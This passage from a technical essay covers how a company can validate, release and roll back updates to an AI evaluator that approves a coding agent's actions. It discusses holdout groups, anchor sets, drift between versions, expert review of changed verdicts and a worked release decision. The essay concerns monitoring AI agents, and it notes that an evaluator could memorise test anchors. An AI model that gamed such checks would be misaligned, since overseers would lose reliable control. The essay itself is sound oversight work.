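The company could restrict the experiment to actions it can easily undo, such as creating test branches. But an effect on branch requests is weak evidence about uploads, so CheckerBoard detection seems more useful in a simulation or a sandbox than on the live evaluator.

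### Holdout groups and randomized review

Using a holdout group doesn't require giving deliberately wrong verdicts. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, suggest such a group for medical risk scores. Doctors treat some patients without using the score, and developers update the score with those patients' data. A larger group makes the update more accurate, but more patients miss any benefit from the score.

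The company could randomly assign a tenth of its teams to a holdout group that uses a frozen evaluator its experts have checked. Suppose uploads fall from 20% to 12% of requests under the current evaluator and from 20% to 18% in the holdout group. Outside causes then explain about two percentage points of the fall, and the evaluator's updates explain about six. Counting uploads requires no human verdicts, so even a small group would provide plenty of data.

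Each group needs its own copy of the agent. If the company trains one shared agent on the current evaluator's verdicts, those verdicts will also affect the holdout group. Even with separate copies, the comparison measures only the effect of updating the evaluator, because the frozen evaluator still influences its own group.

To test whether the evaluator sways approvers, the company can randomize what they see during review. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes. For the company, a coin flip could decide whether a programmer sees "the evaluator would allow this" or "the evaluator would refuse this" next to a request that will not run. If approval rates in the two groups are $a_1$ and $a_0$, the estimated number of requests needed in each group is

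$$N = 3.84\times\frac{2(a_0+a_1)-(a_0+a_1)^2}{2(a_0-a_1)^2}$$

The threshold of 3.84 comes from a chi-squared test at the 5% level. If the displayed verdict raises approvals from 60% to 70%, each group needs about 175 requests; if it raises them only to 62%, each needs about 4,600. With these sample sizes, the average result falls right at the threshold, so the test would detect the rise only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many requests.

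Very small effects may be impossible to detect in practice. Gower-Winter and Krempl analysed data from a fashion website that had placed recommended items in random positions. Position had a tiny effect on clicks in the men's section, and the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The test can also miss effects that cancel each other out, for example when the evaluator makes programmers more lenient about uploads but stricter about deletions.

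Random assignment can speed up or slow down detection. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated a hospital algorithm whose predictions influenced which patients got a follow-up appointment. Randomizing the appointments helped detect changes among patients with the less common treatment, because more patients then received it, but slowed detection among those with the more common treatment. The company should therefore add random reviews mainly where it has few labels, such as for refusals that programmers never see.

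Without randomization, Feng and colleagues' methods can give wrong results if an unrecorded factor, such as a conversation that led a programmer to approve an upload, influenced both the decision and the outcome.

### The limits of anchors

Anchors are the easiest of these checks to repeat, but an outdated label can make a correct evaluator appear to have drifted. Li recommends refreshing anchors periodically. The company should run the old and new sets side by side for a while, or it could mistake a difference between the sets for a change in the evaluator.

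Keeping anchors out of the training data may not be enough, because an evaluator that stores past cases might save an anchor during a routine check and retrieve it at the next one. The company should turn off storage during these checks and keep a second set of anchors that it uses only occasionally. If the evaluator does well on the regular anchors but badly on similar cases from the second set, it has probably memorised the regular ones.

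An anchor set covers only the kinds of case its makers thought to include. A set made before the programmers started using the agent for database migrations would not show how the evaluator handles those requests. Even anchors of a familiar kind can be unrepresentative. In Zhang and Yang's study, the shift in Gemma's scores was nearly three times as large on the anchors as on other proposals. For GPT-5.4 and its successor GPT-5.5, the anchors instead understated the change. The two versions put 12.5% of the anchors on opposite sides of the cutoff, compared with 33% of the larger pool. Adding recent cases of each kind would help, though labelling them takes experts' time.

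Anchors can show that an evaluator has changed, but not whether it should have. Comparisons between people and a frozen model likewise can't show whether ICLR's reviewers or Chatbot Arena's increasingly critical voters were judging better than before. To find out, the company can have experts judge current requests on which the old and new evaluators disagree, without telling them which version gave which verdict. If the versions disagree on 20% of requests, a random sample of 65 would contain only about 13 such cases, so it makes sense to pick all 65 from the disagreements. For uploads from the folder that now holds customer records, the experts should agree with the new evaluator and correct the anchors.

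## Deciding whether to release an update

If experts judge the requests on which the old and new evaluators disagree before the weekend update takes effect, the company can still decide to keep the old one. A careful release has six steps:

1. Collect the week's feedback and filter it. Remove the evaluator's own verdicts, commands that ran under a standing rule and any anchor cases, and note which version of the evaluator was in use for each verdict.
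2. Train a candidate on what remains, then freeze it.
3. Have the candidate, the current version and a fixed early version judge the same recent requests, without acting on the candidate's verdicts.
4. Have experts inspect the verdicts that changed.
5. Release the candidate to a few teams, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong.
6. Keep the current version ready to run again.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a similar procedure for agents that change their own prompts, memories or tools. The team chooses its goals and margins before testing. A candidate must then beat the current version on at least one main goal and stay within a set margin of a fixed reference version on everything the team wants to protect. The team draws the test cases only after freezing the candidate, and draws new ones if it adjusts the candidate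 in response to a result. If the evidence is inconclusive, the team keeps the current version.

The verdicts used for testing also have to be better than the ones used for training. Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, with about half of the updates harmful. When the judge scoring the updates was much too lenient, an ordinary test accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series. A test that first measured this leniency against a trusted reference accepted no harmful updates. But these simulations used at least 5,000 cases for each step, and the company gets 65 expert labels a week.

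### Why comparing with the last version is not enough

One simple measure of an update is the share of verdicts it changes. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models, define the drift between two consecutive versions as

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

where $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as allowing it or passing it to a person. The team estimates this on a lasting set of test cases, and should also test each update on a fresh set. A value above zero isn't a failure, since the update may have corrected mistakes, but it tells the team which requests to inspect.

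This statistic covers one update at a time, so it can stay small while the evaluator moves a long way. Suppose each release flips 2% of the allow-or-refuse verdicts, independently and at random. A flip breaks an agreement with the original version or restores one, so if $a_n$ is the agreement after $n$ releases,

$$a_{n+1} = 0.98\,a_n + 0.02\,(1-a_n) \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad a_n = \frac{1+0.96^n}{2}$$

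| Releases | Agreement with the version before | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 98% | 83% |
| 25 | 98% | 68% |
| 50 | 98% | 56% |

If weekly updates flipped verdicts at random, after about a year the evaluator would agree with the original version little more often than a coin toss would. Real updates don't flip verdicts at random. Agreement would stay higher if the same borderline cases flipped back and forth, and it would fall faster if every update pushed towards leniency, because no flip would restore an agreement.

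Accuracy can slip away in the same manner when each version only has to be "not much worse" than the last. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic programs that answer yes or no. In one simulation the proposed updates gradually got worse. In another they improved for a while, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The programs ended with these sensitivities (the share of true cases they detected):

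| Each update has to pass a test against | Worsening updates | Fluctuating updates |
|---|---|---|
| The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Nothing, because the program never changes | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Testing updates only against the latest version let sensitivity fall by seven points over about nine approved updates. Using only the first version as the baseline prevented that decline, but in the other simulation it lost about half the improvement that the other two tests kept. Comparing each candidate with both the current version and a fixed early one approximates testing it against every approved version and requires fewer comparisons.

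*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the strictest policy's guarantee holds only if the cases stay the same over time. In a simulation where bad updates looked good at certain times, that policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for a program that never changed.

The fixed early version eventually goes out of date too. Lonkar would allow a new reference only after a separate test against the old one. If each replacement $k$ may lose at most $\rho_k$ points, and a candidate may be at most $\varepsilon$ points worse than the latest reference, then the total loss since the original is at most

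$$\varepsilon + \sum_k \rho_k$$

If each update may score up to two points below the current reference, then after the reference has been replaced three times, the next update could score eight points below the original. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) mentions another option, which is to deduct every tolerated loss from a cumulative budget. Neither total is meaningful once the company changes what counts as a right answer, and it then has to relabel its test cases and start again with a new reference.

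### Inspecting the changed verdicts

When two versions give the same verdict on a case, labelling that case can't show which version is better. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) therefore proposes running both versions on unlabelled cases and asking people to label only a sample of the disagreements. Their accuracy can't differ by more than the share of cases on which the versions disagree, so an update that changes very few verdicts may need no labels. In tests on harmless updates to classifiers, 56% passed a one-point tolerance without any labels. Updates that changed more verdicts needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled random cases.

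The number of verdicts an update changes is a poor guide to its harm. Some of Balachandran's harmless updates changed up to 5% of verdicts, while training on data with 30% of the labels corrupted typically changed only 1.5% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points.

A guarantee about average accuracy is also too weak for the company. If 1% of requests are dangerous, an update could start allowing all of them while changing only 1% of verdicts. The company should sort the changed verdicts by kind of request and by direction, and use most of its expert labels on dangerous kinds of request that the update newly allows. It should also count corrected and broken verdicts separately, because an update that corrects 30 and breaks 10 has the same net effect as one that corrects 20 and breaks none. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls the broken ones negative flips, and the release gate in *AgentDevel*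 (2026) checks flips in both directions.

The old version has to judge the requests again alongside the candidate, because it may have produced its stored verdicts under different conditions. If the old version now fails too, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends blocking the release until someone knows why. For example, the provider might have changed the model that both versions run on.

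Replacing the underlying model needs particular care, and the company has to test a new model on its own requests, with the exact prompt it plans to use. In Sunkavalli's study of essay marking, one model family agreed with human markers more after one update and less after the next. The Mistral version that gave nearly all research proposals the same score could still tell good code from bad in Zhang and Yang's tests, and rewording its prompt partly restored its judgement of proposals.

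### Releasing in stages and going back

Even a good test can miss problems that appear only in real use. The company could first run the candidate in the background, then let it decide harmless requests for two teams, and only later let it decide uploads. Lonkar advises teams to decide in advance what the trial's limits are, when to stop it and who can stop it, with stricter terms for riskier changes. The candidate must not change during the trial, or the team will be watching a different version from the one it tested. An evaluator like Hedwig, which learns after every decision, would have to stop learning until the trial ended.

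To go back to the old version of the evaluator, the company has to restore its prompt or weights, along with the stored cases, settings and model it used. If the company has trained the coding agent on the bad evaluator's verdicts, it may have to restore the agent too. These steps can't retrieve customer records that the agent has already uploaded.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a working version of such a system for a small language model that sets its own training tasks. Accuracy on the tests held back for each earlier release may not drop by more than five points. Every release has a permanent record of its parent version, data, training settings and test results, and one command restores the parent. Restoring the parent is enough when a single bad update caused the damage. After 20 weeks of slow drift, the parent would be almost as bad as its successor, so the company should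 also keep a much older version that its experts have checked.

### PromptOps: revising a judge over 500 turns

Few experiments have followed a judge through a series of updates. Kleinkop and colleagues did this with PromptOps, on 500-turn streams from German and English shopping conversations. People had rated the conversations from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. The judge predicted the average of the three ratings, and the researchers measured how far off it was on average. They used two judge models, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4, and five ways of revising the prompt:

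| Method | How it revises the prompt |
|---|---|
| GEPA | A language model reflects on past verdicts and rewrites the prompt, keeping several versions that do well on different cases |
| SIMBA | It adds rules or examples drawn from past cases |
| Rubric Synthesis | A stronger model writes 12 new scoring rubrics, and the best of these and the current one stays |
| Simulated annealing | It changes the set of examples one at a time, occasionally accepting a worse set |
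| Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE) | It learns which sets of examples tend to work and tries similar ones |

Combining these methods and varying their settings gave 23 configurations. The prompt was considered for revision after 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417 turns. With GPT-5.4-nano, the lowest average error was about 0.48, from SIMBA followed by Rubric Synthesis. With Gemma 4, it was about 0.50, from SIMBA alone. Only two configurations, both versions of Rubric Synthesis, were among the best choices for their cost with both models.

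Kleinkop and colleagues then changed the mix of ratings abruptly after turn 214 and tested six configurations with each model. Overall, the revised prompts' advantage over the original prompt shrank right after the change in all 12 cases. By the end all 12 were ahead again, though most hadn't regained their earlier lead. These are median improvements over the original prompt in one of the three kinds of stream:

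| Configuration | Before the change | Right after | After the next revision | After the last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric Synthesis, medium (GPT-5.4-nano) | 55% | −78% | −106% | 36% |
| GEPA, then TPE (GPT-5.4-nano) | 57% | 14% | 24% | 19% |
| SIMBA, medium (Gemma 4) | 53% | 29% | 47% | 52% |

At its worst, Rubric Synthesis had about twice the error of an unrevised prompt, and the first revision after the change didn't help. The way it chose between rubrics may explain this. By default, PromptOps wrote new prompts using the latest cases but tested them on the previous batch. At turn 265, that batch ended at turn 163, so it contained only cases from before the change. A company that compares candidates only on old cases could make the same mistake.

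The researchers also tried revising the prompt whenever the average error over the last 20 or 50 cases reached a threshold. This matched or beat the fixed schedule in seven of eight settings. With the shorter window and the lower threshold, error fell from 0.59 to 0.49 for GEPA and from 0.53 to 0.47 for Rubric Synthesis, but the prompt was revised more often. They tested this with only one judge model and one kind of stream. No method or timing was best throughout, and with three repetitions per condition, small differences could be due to chance.

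The main limit of these results for the company is that the judge received careful human ratings immediately after every turn, so it was learning from $y$ rather than $f$. If the company revised its evaluator whenever programmers disagreed with it too often, careless approvals would pose the same risk as they do with DDM's automatic retraining.

### How Netflix maintains its judges

Netflix uses judges to evaluate recommendation explanations in a real product, and human ratings arrive weekly. During a five-week test on the mobile app, Kong and colleagues drew each sample of about 300 explanations from those that passed at once, those that passed after revision, and those that the system dropped. Including the dropped ones lets raters find wrong rejections as well as wrong approvals. At least three people rate each explanation, and the majority decides the correct label.

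The team scores the judge and each individual rater against these labels. For every measure $M$, such as the share of bad explanations rejected, the judge $J$ has to satisfy

$$M(J) \ge \text{mean}(M(H)) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(H))$$

where $M(H)$ are the raters' own scores. If three raters score 90%, 84% and 78%, the judge needs at least 72%. If they score 94%, 84% and 74%, it needs only 64%. Kong and colleagues chose a moving limit so that a difficult week wouldn't count against the judge. But raters may also disagree because the guidelines are unclear, and a poor judge would then pass more easily.

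When a judge falls below the limit, the system retunes the judge's rubric on the enlarged set of human labels. A person must review the new rubric before Netflix uses it, and Netflix can roll back to the old one. No judge fell below the limit during the test, so Netflix has tried this automatic retuning only offline.

The weekly reviews also revealed problems that the scores didn't reflect. For example, some explanations compared two stand-up specials that had the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When a problem like this recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines and the team retunes the judges to match.

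### Telling an error from a legitimate revision

Suppose a candidate update raises the number of files the coding agent can delete at once from 100 to 300. The programmers' approvals would look the same whether they had good reasons for accepting larger deletions or had stopped reading the requests.

The company can start by asking whether the facts or the rule has changed. If the company now keeps better backups, which someone can check, the higher limit may follow from an existing rule that deletions must be recoverable. Likewise, the rule against sending out customer records didn't change when the records moved to a different folder. If nothing has changed except what programmers will accept, the higher limit is a change of substance, because the same request in the same circumstances now gets a different answer.

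Substantive changes can still be right. If careful reviewers who haven't seen the evaluator's verdicts also accept the larger deletions and can explain why, the programmers have probably learned something. If only hurried programmers accept them, carelessness is more likely. But careful people can disagree about how much risk is worth taking, and collecting more labels won't resolve that disagreement, so the company needs a policy on who decides.

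**The company could fix the standard and let the evaluator learn only how to apply it.** It would write down rules such as "customer records never leave our systems", and the evaluator would learn only how to recognise customer records. The best argument for this is that careless feedback cannot change the rule, and anchor labels stay valid as long as the facts behind them do. The drawback is that the company may keep enforcing a rule that its own experts now think is wrong. It is also hard to keep the standard separate from its application, because an evaluator that learns to treat fewer files as customer records weakens the rule even if the wording stays the same.

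Freezing the evaluator as well wouldn't keep its accuracy constant. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, tested unchanging judges on 35 public versions of a coding agent, using software tests to determine which code changes worked. The judges wrongly accepted failed changes more often when the agent was more capable. Anchors can't reveal this because they contain old outputs. Correcting the judges with error rates measured on the previous agent raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

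**Approvals could revise the standard within limits.** Programmers often know better than a central team what is normal in their own projects, and they can respond the same day. Cursor's customers have accumulated far more learned rules for Bugbot than any committee could have discussed. Limiting the total change from a fixed reference would contain the damage from bad approvals, but it wouldn't correct the direction in which they push the standard. If programmers became more lenient by two points a week and the limit was five points, the evaluator would reach the limit in the third week and stay there. The limit would then determine the standard, and somebody would still have to choose that limit.

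**An organization can require a named authority to approve substantive changes.** A security lead can find out why a change happened, take responsibility for it, and consider people who never click "approve" themselves, such as the customers in the records. Abbas and colleagues argue that operators shouldn't set risk limits alone, because looser limits make more of their systems look acceptable. They also argue that operators should publish their reasons. Requiring approval delays updates and takes up experts' time. An authority with 50 changes to sign every Friday may also start approving them out of habit, as programmers do. Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise for medical software: experts do a thorough review every couple of years, and automatic tests handle the updates in between.

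The company can set different policies for different rules. It could let approvals change the rules for creating test branches, where mistakes are easy to undo. Changes to the rules for uploads, access rights and large deletions should need the security lead's signature. A few rules, such as the one about customer records, could stay fixed unless management changes them.

### A worked release decision

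At the ratios in OpenAI's snapshot, the company's evaluator handles about 240,000 requests a week and refuses about 2,300. Suppose this weekend's candidate judges the same requests and changes 600 verdicts. It newly allows 300 branch requests and 100 uploads, and newly refuses 200 uploads from the folder that now holds customer records. The experts spend their 65 labels on these changes. The company set the blocking conditions in advance:

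| Check | Result | Blocks the release if | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 anchor cases | 97 right, as before | It newly allows a dangerous anchor | Pass |
| 200 known dangerous requests | Refuses 180, up from 178 | It refuses fewer than the current version | Pass |
| Newly refused uploads | 15 of 15 reviewed are right | More than two are wrong | Pass |
| Newly allowed branch requests | 20 of 20 reviewed are right | More than two are wrong | Pass |
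| Newly allowed uploads | 6 of 30 reviewed would expose internal data | Any would expose data | **Block** |
| Comparison with last spring's version | Newly allows 400 requests that no recorded policy change explains | There are more than 200 | **Block** |

This update is excellent by most averages. It changes only 0.25% of verdicts, so it would pass a one-point tolerance without anyone labeling any cases. If the reviewed cases are typical, about 580 of the 600 changes are improvements. It also agrees with the programmers more often than the current version does, but the company ignores that figure because it trained the candidate on their approvals.

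The other 20 changes are uploads that would expose internal data every week. With only 30 reviewed, the true number could be from about 8 to 39, but even 8 would be unacceptable. A trial with two teams wouldn't be a sensible way to learn more, since nobody can undo those uploads. The anchors missed the problem because none of them involved the server in question.

The company therefore keeps the current evaluator. The 200 new refusals are correct and urgent, so the security lead adds a separate rule for that folder to enforce them, after checking that it blocks nothing else. The team then traces the approvals behind the bad uploads, corrects them in the log and trains another candidate. It also adds some of the 30 reviewed uploads to the anchor set and draws new requests to test the next candidate.

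The company needs to investigate the comparison with the spring version separately, because earlier updates may have already started allowing some of those 400 requests. The experts review a sample of these requests, starting with uploads. If they find dangerous uploads that the current evaluator also allows, keeping the current evaluator isn't safe either, and the company has to have a person review uploads of that kind until it has a better version.
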